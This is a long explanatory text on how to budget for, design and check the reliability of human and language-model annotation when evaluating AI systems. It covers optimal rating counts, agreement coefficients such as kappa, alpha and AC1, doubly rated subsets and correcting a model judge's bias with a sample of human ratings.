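GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or building a financial spreadsheet. For the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, experts in the relevant occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work by models and by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour to grade on average. When Patwardhan and colleagues timed only each expert's first grading of a task, the average was 109 minutes, or $86 at median wages. They say $86 probably understates the market price because their experts were unusually experienced.

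Each model produced three outputs for every task, and three people graded each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. One person would need nearly a full working year to do them at an hour each. At $86 each, they would cost about $170,000, though graders presumably work faster once they know a task.

Even these experts, whom OpenAI had interviewed, trained and tested, agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A tie against a win counts as half an agreement, so two people choosing at random among win, tie and loss would score 56%. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The grader is much cheaper, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts, partly because it agreed with them less about the work of capable OpenAI models.

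### Rating whole answers or single sentences

A team can also change how much of each response an annotator judges. Bologna and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app and collected one answer to each from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six other physicians, hired at $25 an hour, judged whether the answers were correct, were relevant and communicated risks. Three of the six judged each answer. In one condition, the physicians rated whole answers. In the other, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences from each answer, one at a time.

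The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if everyone picked categories at random. They analysed the sentence ratings first on a three-point scale and then after combining them into one yes-or-no verdict per answer.

| Quality | Whole answers | Sentences, three-point scale | Sentences, combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
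| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a fact within one sentence, whereas relevance depends on the whole answer. This is plausible, but the improvement in agreement on correctness may overstate how well sentence ratings work. All three sources had average correctness scores between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 when physicians rated individual sentences. When nearly everything is correct, physicians who mark everything as correct will agree almost perfectly, and this version of kappa does not adjust for that.

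Rating a whole answer took an average of 239 seconds, or $1.66 at the physicians' pay, while rating the six sentences took 460 seconds, or $3.19. The researchers therefore tried using only three of the sentences, which would halve the cost to about that of rating the whole answer.

The averages from three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with those from all six, but this is partly because the three sentences are among the six. The correlation would be about 0.71 even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated. A stronger argument for rating only three sentences is that physicians' ratings of correctness varied less with this method than with whole answers, at a similar price. A team checking medical facts could reasonably rate three sentences per answer, but it should judge relevance on the whole answer.

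### When an expensive prompt justifies more ratings

With a fixed number of ratings, one per response gives the most precise average. With a fixed amount of money this may change, because the company pays for a new prompt as well as a new rating. Leaving annotators' leanings aside, the variance of the average is (s_I² + s_E²/K)/N, and each prompt with its ratings costs c_N + K × c_K. The product of the two is smallest when

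K = √(s_E²/s_I² × c_N/c_K)

Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, derive the same rule for medical trials in which several patients share a therapist. The therapist corresponds to the prompt and the patients to its ratings.

In the five-point example, s_E²/s_I² is 1.0/0.64, or 1.56. If a rating costs $2 and a prompt costs $1, the formula gives 0.88 ratings per pair, so the company should collect one. If a prompt costs $10 instead, the formula gives 2.8, or about three. With ratings at $2, a second rating is worth buying when a prompt costs more than $2.56, and a third when it costs more than $7.68.

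| Cost of a prompt | Best K | Extra cost of using K = 1 | Extra cost of using K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | None | 38% |
| $5 | 2 | 12% | 4% |
| $10 | 3 | 26% | None |
| $50 | 6 | 71% | 9% |

The last two columns show how much more the company would spend on prompts and ratings than with the best K to reach the same precision. If K is off by one rating per response, the extra cost is usually small, so the company needs only a rough idea of its prices. Prompts drawn from its own logs are probably cheap enough to justify one rating per response.

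Prompts in GDPval are at the other extreme. For each task, the models' work is compared with a professional's, which took nearly seven hours on average and was worth $361 at median wages. If each rating costs $86 and the variances are those of the five-point example, the best K for a study of one model would be three. But Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models against the same human work, so one more rating per model adds $602 to the cost of each task, and the best K falls to one. By this calculation, the second and third graders were an inefficient way to make the averages more precise, although the researchers needed them to measure how often experts agree.

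Medical schools face a similar choice when they interview applicants at a series of short stations. *Cutting costs of multiple mini-interviews*, which analyses admissions in Hamburg, found that adding stations was more cost-efficient than adding raters at each one. Twelve stations with one rater each would have been about as reliable as the procedure the school used in 2010 and would have saved $10,000, or $50 per applicant. The main obstacle was finding enough adjacent rooms. A company evaluating a language model may similarly run out of real customer questions.

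### Recruiting and training

Training costs favour a small team, since the company must pay to train each new annotator. In *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), three linguistics students checked factual claims in chatbot conversations. Each received $200 for a one-hour live training session, a 15-minute training video and just under seven hours of work. About $30 of each payment covered training, excluding the cost of the trainer's time.

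Suppose the company has a budget of $760. It spends $60 to train each annotator and $2 on each rating, and it gets its prompts free. It collects one rating per pair.

| Annotators | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 320 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 260 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 200 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 140 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.16 |

With six annotators, the company spends almost half its budget on training and gives up 150 prompts. It still gets a much better estimate than with one annotator, because extra prompts don't reduce one annotator's bias. With ten annotators, training takes so much of the budget that the study has too few prompts.

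The square-root rule also gives the best workload. With one rating per response, each annotator should judge about

√((s_I² + s_E²)/s_R² × c_R/(c_N + c_K))

items, which is 35 here. The budget doesn't appear in the formula, so a company with twice the money should hire about twice as many people and give each of them the same amount of work. If training costs $500 instead of $60, the best workload rises only to about 100. A sole annotator who judges several hundred items is therefore hard to justify on training costs alone if the company wants a result that applies to other people.

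The company doesn't know s_R², and Candel and van Breukelen recommend planning for the worst value that seems plausible. If that value is 0.10 instead of 0.04, the best number of annotators rises from six to seven. If the true value is 0.04, using seven annotators instead of six raises the standard error only from 0.122 to 0.124.

Recruitment can also cost more than it first seems, because some paid annotators produce ratings the team can't use. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had people decide whether "they" was singular, plural or generic in Reddit comments. Crowdworkers cost $41 per 100 comments, but Hartmann kept only 18 of the 41 who claimed expertise in English, which raised the cost to $93 per 100 comments with usable labels. Students recruited locally cost $69.

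The selection rule explains much of the loss that Hartmann attributes to inattentive crowdworkers. It removed people who did worse than chance on certain items and then kept only the better half of the rest, so even a careful group would have lost about half its members. The whole group of crowdworkers cost $60 per 100 correct answers, compared with $85 for the students.

A company that asks for preferences can't screen annotators afterwards by checking their answers against correct ones, so it should do more of its screening before the study. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a study of responses adapted to individual users, used a pilot to choose its three annotators based on the quality and consistency of their work, and paid them about $18 an hour. The company should include in c_R what it pays the candidates it rejects.

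### The price of a wrong decision

A cheap study can end up costing more if it leads the company to keep the worse system. Say that this mistake would cost $20,000 in extra support calls, and that B is better by 0.2 points. If the company spends its $760 on one annotator, the average will favour A about 17% of the time. If it spends the same amount on six annotators, this falls to 5%, and the expected loss drops from about $3,400 to $1,000.

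Having a second annotator judge 40 of the 200 pairs would add $80. These extra ratings would improve the average less than 40 new prompts would, but low agreement between annotators can show that they don't understand the rubric.

The value of this check depends on how often rubrics fail. Suppose that one rubric in 20 is so unclear that the study's result is no better than a coin toss, and that the second ratings expose half of these failures in time to fix them. The check then prevents a wrong decision in 1.25% of studies, which saves an average of $250 per study if a wrong decision costs $20,000. The check costs $80, plus an average of about $10 for the times the company has to collect all its ratings again. It is worth paying for if a wrong decision would cost more than about $7,200.

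At GDPval's $86 per rating, the same check would cost $3,440 and would pay for itself only on a decision worth more than about $310,000. The assumed failure rate of rubrics matters as much as the price of a rating. For a team writing its first rubric, one in four may be more realistic than one in 20. At that rate, and with $2 ratings, the check would pay for itself on any decision worth more than about $2,100.

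## Checking agreement on a doubly rated subset

When ten annotators each judge a different block of 20 pairs, the company can't tell whether they read the rubric the same way. To check without paying for every judgment twice, it can have a second annotator independently judge a small part of the pairs, called the doubly rated subset, and use the agreement there as an estimate for the rest.

### The procedure

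The order of the steps matters, because discussion between annotators spoils any measurement that comes after it.

1. Pilot the rubric. Two or three people independently rate the same 20 to 50 items, preferably ones that the study won't use.
2. Revise the rubric. They discuss their disagreements, write their decisions into the rubric with examples, and try it on new items.
3. Draw a random subset of the study's items.
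4. Have a second person rate the subset blind, without seeing the first ratings.
5. Compute agreement before anyone discusses the ratings.
6. Examine the disagreements one by one.
7. Decide whether single rating may continue, by a rule chosen before the results came in.

In the second step, it is essential to try the rubric on new items. In *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023), pairs of researchers wrote guidelines for rating chatbot responses. Two of the pairs rated 50 responses, then discussed them for up to half an hour and rated them again in a new order, repeating this until their average agreement passed a threshold. Agreement dropped in both pairs when they moved on to 50 new responses, because these raised cases that their rules didn't cover. Agreement on items that annotators have already discussed therefore overestimates their agreement on the rest of a study.

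The random subset should include some of every annotator's work. The first 50 items are a poor choice because annotators are still learning, and the 50 hardest would understate agreement. The company could draw five pairs from each annotator's block and send them to different colleagues. The result would reflect agreement between typical pairs of annotators, and one eccentric second annotator could distort only part of it.

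*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a good procedure for the blind rating. Two people checked the output of the paper's software, which answers questions from a set of documents. Both received the same written protocol and worked only from the material on screen. Neither could see the other's labels, and they agreed not to discuss them until both had finished. They could record doubtful cases in a notes field, which makes it easier to review disagreements later.

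The second ratings should also come soon after the first. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labelled tweets at their own pace, and more than a day separated the first and last label on 60% of the tweets. Agreement was lower in batches with longer gaps. The longest gaps came in later batches, at busy times in the university calendar, so fatigue or haste may explain the lower agreement just as well as the delay does.

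### Computing Cohen's kappa

Suppose the company also asks whether each response answers the customer's question, and two people independently label the same 50 responses.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 36 | 4 |
| First annotator: no | 4 | 6 |

They agree on 42 of the 50, or 84%. Some of that agreement would occur even if neither read the responses. Each says yes 80% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would both say yes on 64% of responses and both say no on 4%, for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the annotators covered. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

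κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

Kappa is 1 when annotators agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Fifty items give only a rough estimate. The standard error of kappa is approximately √(p_o × (1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e), where n is the number of doubly rated items. Here it is 0.16, and the 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.82. (A more exact formula gives 0.20 to 0.80.) At $2 per rating, larger subsets with the same proportions would give:

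| Doubly rated items | Cost of the second ratings | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| 100 | $200 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 200 | $400 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 400 | $800 | 0.39 to 0.61 |

The width of the confidence interval for agreement depends on the number of doubly rated items and hardly at all on the size of the study, unless the subset is a large part of it. A fixed percentage, such as 10% of the items, is therefore a bad way to choose the subset's size. It would give 20 items in a study of 200, which is too few to learn much, and 4,000 in a study of 40,000, which is probably more than anyone needs.

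Items rated on a longer scale can carry more information. Lee and colleagues used a five-point scale and a version of kappa that gives partial credit when ratings are close. From a pilot, they estimated that kappa's margin of error was about ±0.1 with 50 items and ±0.05 with 400.

A small subset can still show whether a rubric has failed completely. If the company double-rates 40 pairs and the annotators pick the same winner in 29, agreement is 72.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 86%. The interval excludes the 50% agreement expected if annotators chose at random, but it is too wide to distinguish good agreement from mediocre, so the company shouldn't report the result as evidence of either.

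The table of counts also contains information that kappa leaves out. When either annotator says yes, the other agrees 90% of the time, but when either says no, the other agrees only 60% of the time. An engineer who plans to study the "no" responses needs the second figure. The direction of the disagreements matters too. If the first annotator had said yes in all eight disputed cases, one of them would clearly be applying a stricter standard, yet kappa would rise slightly, to 0.52, because less agreement is expected by chance when annotators say yes at different rates.

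### Coefficients for other kinds of data

Kappa in its basic form suits two annotators who sort items into unordered categories. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews the alternatives, of which these are the most useful for a small study:

| Data | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two annotators, ordered categories such as poor, fair and good | Weighted kappa |
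| Any number of annotators, any type of scale, some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| One category much more common than the others | Gwet's AC1, or AC2 for ordered categories, alongside kappa |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the annotators' actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement, for instance by counting mismatched labels or squaring the difference between two scores. Alpha can be calculated when some ratings are missing, so it suits a pool in which each item goes to a different pair of people. For two annotators with complete categorical data, alpha is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa, although James describes them as mathematically equivalent. Alpha is calculated by pooling both annotators' answers to estimate chance, with a small correction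 for sample size. On the 50 responses, alpha is 0.505 and kappa is 0.500.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, the estimate is 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the annotators put in one category. On the 50 responses, chance agreement is 0.68 under kappa and 0.32 under AC1, which raises the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.76. These values would give readers very different impressions of the same table, so a report must name the coefficient it uses.

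The right version of the intraclass correlation depends on who rated which items. A one-way version suits cases where different people rate each item. If the same two people rate the whole subset and represent annotators in general, a two-way version that counts differences in strictness as disagreement is better. Another version excludes those differences, so it can be high even when one person scores everything a point lower, and so can an ordinary correlation.

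Each version also has two forms, one for a single rating and one for the average of several. The company needs the single-rating form because most of its items have only one rating.

### Thresholds and the decision to continue

Landis and Koch proposed the best-known scale for kappa in 1977. It runs from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair" (to 0.40), "moderate" (to 0.60) and "substantial" (to 0.80) to "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Lee and colleagues cite them for the common view that 0.6 to 0.8 is enough, and chose 0.7 for their own study. Krippendorff was stricter. He asked for 0.80 but allowed tentative conclusions above 0.667. James reports that medical and psychological researchers often look for an intraclass correlation of 0.75.

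These numbers deserve less trust than they get. The interval for the 50 responses, 0.18 to 0.82, includes values in every grade on Landis and Koch's scale from "slight" to "almost perfect". James also describes work by Wong and colleagues, who argue that fixed thresholds are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks and suggest comparing agreement with the level reached when the annotation is replicated.

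A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how the ratings will be used. In a preference task where neither option is generally favoured, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is about 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's contractors therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, below a threshold of 0.6. The comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 was still convincing because the gap was large, and lower agreement mainly means that a comparison needs more items. The same kappa would be a serious problem for a team that wanted to use the ratings to block individual responses.

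The company should therefore base its rule for when to keep using single ratings on the decision it has to make. To choose between A and B, it might continue with single ratings if agreement on 40 pairs is clearly above 50% and the disagreements show no pattern favouring one system. Reporting how often B gives harmful advice requires more evidence, including evidence that annotators agree about the responses they flag.

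Patterns in the disagreements are often more useful than the coefficient. Suppose a second person rates 40 of the product specialist's pairs and the two disagree on 11. If seven of the 11 involve refunds, the rubric probably says too little about refunds, which the company can fix. If the second person preferred B in ten of the 11, the two have different leanings, since chance alone would produce a split that lopsided only about 1% of the time, and the company needs more annotators.

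If the rubric changes at this stage, the company has to collect the affected ratings again, because those made under the old version don't measure the same thing as those made under the new one. It should also avoid correcting only the ratings in the subset after a discussion, because those items would then be rated by a different standard from the others.

### When nearly every rating is the same

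Chance-corrected coefficients can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. Rehman and colleagues asked their annotators whether the passages their system retrieved supported each statement in a reference answer. For 30 statements about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, one annotator said yes to all 30 and the other to 29. They agreed on 96.7%, but kappa was exactly 0. Because one annotator always said yes, the two agreed exactly as often as the other said yes, which is also the rate of agreement expected by chance under kappa's formula. AC1 for the same ratings was 0.966.

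When rating relevance, both annotators gave full marks to every answer about two of the three documents. Kappa was undefined for those documents because the formula divides zero by zero. The annotators weren't generally unreliable, since they agreed on 95.3% of judgments about whether retrieved passages from *Alice* were useful, with a kappa of 0.89. Both answers were common on that question. They agreed about as often, 95.4% of the time, on whether statements about anatomy had support, but kappa was only 0.60.

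*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports the same problem with scores. Three people rated 100 answers from the Danish national encyclopedia's question-answering system from 1 to 5. For faithfulness, meaning whether the retrieved sources supported the answer, scores averaged 4.78 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01. Alpha was 0.50 for relevance and 0.60 for the quality of the retrieved sources, where scores averaged about 4.2 and varied more.

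An alpha of 0.01 means that the three annotators did no better than chance at agreeing which answers were less faithful, although there were few such answers. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the value to the lack of variation and say that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near zero if nearly every item received the same rating. This overstates the effect, because alpha would have been 1 if all three had given their few low scores to the same answers.

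They add that the annotators' average still correlated at 0.59 with an automated judge's scores. That is hard to reconcile with the alpha, because by the Spearman–Brown formula, an average of three such unreliable scores should not correlate much above 0.17 with anything. Perhaps one annotator was stricter throughout, which would lower alpha but leave the correlation mostly unchanged.

The safety officer's study shows why it can be a mistake to dismiss a low kappa as a quirk of lopsided data and report AC1 instead. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, independently of each other.

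| Share of responses that are harmful | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The annotators are equally skilled in both rows, so comparing kappa between studies with different frequencies would be unfair to the team with the rarer problem. But the low kappa of 0.23 does reflect a real problem, because when one annotator flags a response in the first row, the other agrees only 28% of the time. An officer who read only the AC1 of 0.89 would trust those flags far too much.

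In a real example, Rehman and colleagues compared their software's automated judge with the annotators on one document. The two agreed on whether a statement was supported for 93% of statements, and AC1 was 0.93. Kappa was −0.01, because the judge and the annotators hardly ever marked the same statements as unsupported. For lopsided data, the company should publish the table of counts and report how often annotators agreed on the rare answer. If the subset contains almost no examples of that answer, it can't show whether annotators would recognise one, and the company needs to find more.

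### A subset chosen to contain failures

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) deliberately added failures. They put 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to four language models. Two annotators divided the 4,496 responses between them and labelled each one once, as aligned with the declaration, partially aligned, misaligned or not applicable. The study pooled their ratings.

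To check agreement, each annotator labelled 135 responses drawn at random from the other's share, for a total of 270, or about 6% of all responses. At least a third of the subset had to be misaligned responses, and it had to cover all 30 articles of the declaration and all four models. The annotators agreed on 81.9% of the subset, and weighted kappa was 0.80. Having a second annotator label every response would have taken 4,226 more ratings.

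Misaligned responses are overrepresented in the subset, since they made up only about a quarter of the full dataset. This could have raised or lowered the 81.9%, depending on whether the annotators found misaligned responses easier or harder to label than the rest. It probably raised weighted kappa, because two people labelling at random would disagree more often on a mixture with more misaligned responses, which makes the same number of real disagreements smaller relative to chance.

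The benefit is small here. Assuming the annotators disagreed equally often about every kind of response, a representative subset would have given a weighted kappa of about 0.78 if exactly a third of the actual subset was misaligned, or about 0.76 if half was.

Raad and colleagues' use of quadratic weights matters more. On a three-step scale, these weights give three-quarters credit when annotators choose neighbouring labels. Without partial credit, kappa would be roughly 0.70 instead of 0.80. Partial credit is reasonable, since confusing "partially aligned" with "misaligned" is a smaller error than confusing "aligned" with "misaligned". But the 0.80 isn't comparable with another study's unweighted kappa.

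A team that over-samples failures because a behaviour is rare has to correct for this when estimating agreement. Suppose the safety officer's second annotator judges all 67 flagged responses and a random 67 of the 933 others. The two annotators would agree on about 28% of the flagged responses and 95% of the rest. Treating the 134 responses as a random sample gives 61% agreement. Weighting each group by its share of the study gives the correct figure, 0.067 × 28% + 0.933 × 95%, or about 90%. The officer can apply the same weights to the four counts in the agreement table before calculating kappa.

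The subset's other limitation is that the two annotators had also written the questions. Raad and colleagues acknowledge this and point to their written criteria and the annotators' high agreement as safeguards. The criteria help, but high agreement between two people who designed the test together is weak evidence that outsiders would label the responses the same way.

### Agreement within one team

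Lee and colleagues tested what happens when several teams each work hard to agree internally. They formed six pairs from among themselves and gave every pair the same chatbot responses and the same one-line definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Each pair wrote its own guidelines without talking to the others.

The two pairs that could discuss and re-rate the same responses both reached the target kappa of 0.7. The other four had to move on to new responses after each discussion, and none reached it. In the successful pairs, partners agreed with each other more than with the other pair on all three qualities. The two pairs had settled on different rules. For information content, one judged specificity, while the other considered length and correctness. Appropriateness was less of a problem because every pair asked roughly whether the response made sense as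 a reply.

The researchers then gave each pair's guidelines to crowdworkers. These are the average agreement figures for the four sets of guidelines written without re-rating:

| Quality | Crowdworkers using the same guidelines | Crowdworkers using different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The gap between the columns supports the argument, but it is modest and has exceptions. Crowdworkers using the fifth and sixth pairs' guidelines agreed on appropriateness more across the two groups (0.57) than within either (0.38 and 0.47). The low figures in the middle column may matter more in practice. All these crowdworkers had passed a trial in which their average agreement with the researchers exceeded 0.7, yet they agreed much less with one another in the main task. Part of the drop is probably because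 some of them passed the single short trial by luck. The written guidelines also seem to have conveyed only part of what the researchers had worked out in conversation.

The company can test this cheaply by choosing a second annotator who took no part in writing the rubric and giving that person only the written version. Agreement will probably be lower than between two colleagues who discussed the pilot, but it will be better evidence of whether another team could repeat the study.

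### Errors that annotators miss together

A second annotator can also miss what the first one missed. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers did a first pass to mark factual errors in short sections of chatbot answers to medical questions. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 85% of sections, but Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.15, because in nearly all of those cases both found no error. There were only six sections where all annotators agreed there was an error.

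Cecil and Freedman then collected 834 sections that might contain errors. The first annotators had disagreed about 402 of them, and only a language model, GPT-5, had raised a concern about another 389. Medical experts and fact-checkers each reviewed all 834 sections, with the fact-checkers looking for published evidence. The researchers recruited both groups through Prolific and relied on its certification of their skills. Both groups found errors in most of the sections. A typical first-pass annotator had caught only 21% of the errors the experts identified and 20% of those the fact-checkers identified.

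A majority vote would make this worse. If three annotators each notice 20% of errors independently, at least two of them will notice the same error only 10% of the time. Treating a section as suspect when any of the three flags it would catch 49% of errors. Majority voting suits judgments in which mistakes go in both directions, but annotators searching long medical answers mostly err by overlooking problems. It is better to have an expert examine every flag.

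The 20% is uncertain. Apart from 35 sections where the researchers had tried to plant an error, the reviewers saw only sections that the annotators or GPT-5 had flagged, so the true figure could be lower. But the reviewers also read the comments with each flag before giving a final verdict, and a persuasive comment may have led them to accept errors that weren't there, which would make the first annotators look worse than they were.

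The reviewers also disagreed with each other. The experts and the fact-checkers reached the same verdict on 73% of the 834 sections. In 18%, only the experts found an error, and in 9%, only the fact-checkers did. Two experts reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. The sections were chosen because they looked doubtful, so agreement on a random sample might be quite different. Still, a company that sends disputed responses to one expert should treat the verdict as a better-informed rating that another expert might not share.

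### When one person rates everything

A single annotator can still check their own consistency by rating some items again after a delay. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls this the standard method, though it takes time and money, and the results can also reflect carelessness or fatigue that has little to do with the task.

Suppose the product specialist judges 50 randomly chosen pairs again two weeks later, in a new order and without seeing the earlier choices, and makes the same choice on 44. The agreement rate is 88%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. If the six changes are random slips, each rating has about a 6% chance of being a slip. If all six went from A to B, the specialist's standard has probably drifted.

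Some drift occurs because annotators learn as they work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured how practice changed annotators' labels for texts that try to influence people. The annotators labelled the same texts before and after the main work. The company could do something similar by including pairs from the specialist's first day among the repeats. If those choices change much more than later ones, the specialist should judge the early pairs again.

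Some parts of a judgment can also be more stable than others. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in every myth. A specialist might keep preferring the same responses but give different reasons, so the company should check each question on its form separately.

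Hiding repeated items in the main task avoids the need for a separate session. In *NaijaS2ST*, Maltais, Jeon and colleagues (2026) inserted five repeated items into each of their long surveys on translated speech. Five are enough to catch someone clicking at random, but far too few to measure consistency. The delay before an item is repeated also needs to be long enough for memory to fade. In *Correction as Annotation*, the author also had no record of earlier decisions when making the later ones, which is a good rule for any such check.

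Having the same annotator rate responses twice doesn't reveal a consistent bias. The annotator in the earlier example who disliked long answers could repeat every choice, and one who can't spot errors in code will miss the same errors both times.

Repeat ratings by the same specialist are most informative alongside a second person's ratings. If the specialist matches their own earlier choices 88% of the time but matches a colleague only 72% of the time, the specialist's inconsistency can't explain all of their disagreement. Either the colleague is less consistent or the two want different things from an answer. Having the specialist judge 40 pairs again costs about as much as having the colleague judge them, so a company that can afford only one check should choose the colleague, if a qualified one is available.

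## Using a language model as the second annotator

If no qualified colleague is available, the company can prompt a language model to judge the pairs instead. A language-model judge usually costs far less per rating than the $2 the company pays for a human one. The company could use the judge to check the product specialist's work, or to extend a small set of human ratings to many more prompts. It could also treat the specialist's ratings as the standard and test whether the judge is good enough to take over, but of the three uses, this is the one that single human ratings support least well.

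### Checking one person's ratings

Suppose the specialist and the judge each pick the worse response on 17% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 72% of pairs and be right on 96% of those. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The company can therefore use disagreements to find pairs to look at again, but not to decide whose choice to keep.

Now suppose both favor long answers. On 10% of pairs the worse response is longer and both always choose it. Each still errs on 17% of pairs overall, but their other mistakes are independent. Agreement rises to 87%, but they are now right only 88% of the time when they agree, so the company has less reason to trust their agreement. Rereading the disputed pairs would not help, because the two agree on every pair where length misled them both.

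The company should therefore have someone reread a random sample of the agreed pairs too. It can also check whether B still leads when the two responses are about equally long.

How well model judges agree with people varies widely by task. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 collections of human ratings. For GPT-4o, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.84 on a test of instruction following to −0.24 on the safety of chatbot conversations. On tasks with numerical scores, every model matched non-experts better than experts. The researchers tentatively suggest that non-experts and models both rely on surface features. If so, a model may disagree with a specialist because the specialist looks past those features, which is why the company chose a specialist. The models tested are now old, but agreement still varies by task with newer ones.

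### Contradictory human studies

Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, used language models as judges to decide which of two conflicting human studies to believe. They took three evaluations that other researchers had each repeated twice, once confirming the original result and once contradicting it. The evaluations covered explanations of fact-checks, summaries of meetings and reports on basketball games. They turned the original instructions into prompts and replaced the human raters with groups of three or four open models.

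On the meeting summaries, the average scores from all nine groups of models correlated at 0.89 to 0.98 with the original study and the repetition that confirmed it, but at only −0.15 to 0.06 with the other repetition. The models' scores also agreed more with the original on the other two evaluations, though less clearly for grammar. Huidrom and Belz suspect that some of the contradictory results came from data-processing mistakes, such as a reversed sign or scores matched to the wrong items.

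The agreement among the judges is less impressive than it looks. The nine groups drew on only six models, so any two groups shared at least two. Also, one of the seven sets of meeting summaries was written by people, and every evaluation ranked that set first except the contradictory one, which ranked it third. Among the six automatic systems alone, the correlations between the groups of models and the original study, calculated from the published averages, are only about 0.2 to 0.6. The judges did help expose the contradictory study, but telling two similar systems apart is harder.

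Huidrom and Belz recommend this check when comparable human studies strongly disagree and several different models all firmly agree with the same study. They add that model judges could help confirm a single human evaluation, as in the company's case. That confirmation would be weaker, because the company has no second human study that could reveal a bias the specialist and the models share.

### Human and model judges at TREC

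The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is an annual programme for testing search systems. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on 45 entries that answered questions with citations. For each sentence, the judges decided whether the first cited passage supported it fully, partly or not at all. The human judges worked from scratch on 22 topics and saw GPT-4o's label first on 14 others.

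Human annotators and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time when the humans worked from scratch, and 72% of the time when the humans saw the model's label first. The topics differed, but part of the increase probably came from people going along with the model's label. This is another reason to keep second ratings blind.

GPT-4o was also more lenient than the human judges. If partial support counts as half, its labels on the first 22 topics average 0.64, against 0.53 for theirs. The two still produced similar rankings of the entries, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. As with human annotators, disagreement on individual items affected the averages much less.

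Another person then judged 537 of the disputed sentences again. On the topics where the first judges had worked from scratch, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the first judge 31% of the time and with neither 18% of the time. Some of the first judges had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. This suggests that a team shouldn't assume the human is right when a human and a model disagree, but the evidence comes from only one person's judgments. The new judge may also have sided with GPT-4o partly because they were more lenient than the first judges, since they chose "full support" for half of the sentences while the first judges chose "no support" for 47%.

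A second language model would have been a poor tie-breaker. Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o on these disputed sentences much more than the new human judge did (kappa of 0.60 versus 0.29). Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that different models tend to give similar labels. The company would therefore gain less from adding a second model than a second person.

### Extending a small set of human ratings

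GPT-4o's leniency wouldn't matter much if a team could measure it and subtract it. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). To estimate a win rate, the company would follow these steps:

1. The judge rates every pair.
2. People rate a random sample of the pairs, without seeing the judge's choices.
3. The company subtracts the judge's average on that sample from the people's average.
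4. It adds the difference to the judge's average on the remaining pairs.

If f is the judge's rating of a pair, Y is the human rating, n is the number of pairs that people rated and M is the number they didn't, the estimate is

(1/M) × Σ f (over the M unrated pairs) + (1/n) × Σ (Y − f) (over the n rated pairs)

Suppose the company adds 1,800 prompts to its original 200 and runs the judge on all 2,000 pairs. People have rated only the original 200, which are a random sample of all 2,000. On those 200, people chose B 112 times (56%) and the judge chose B 124 times (62%), so the judge overstates B's win rate by 6 points. On the other 1,800 pairs, the judge chose B 63% of the time. The corrected estimate is 63% minus 6 points, or 57%.

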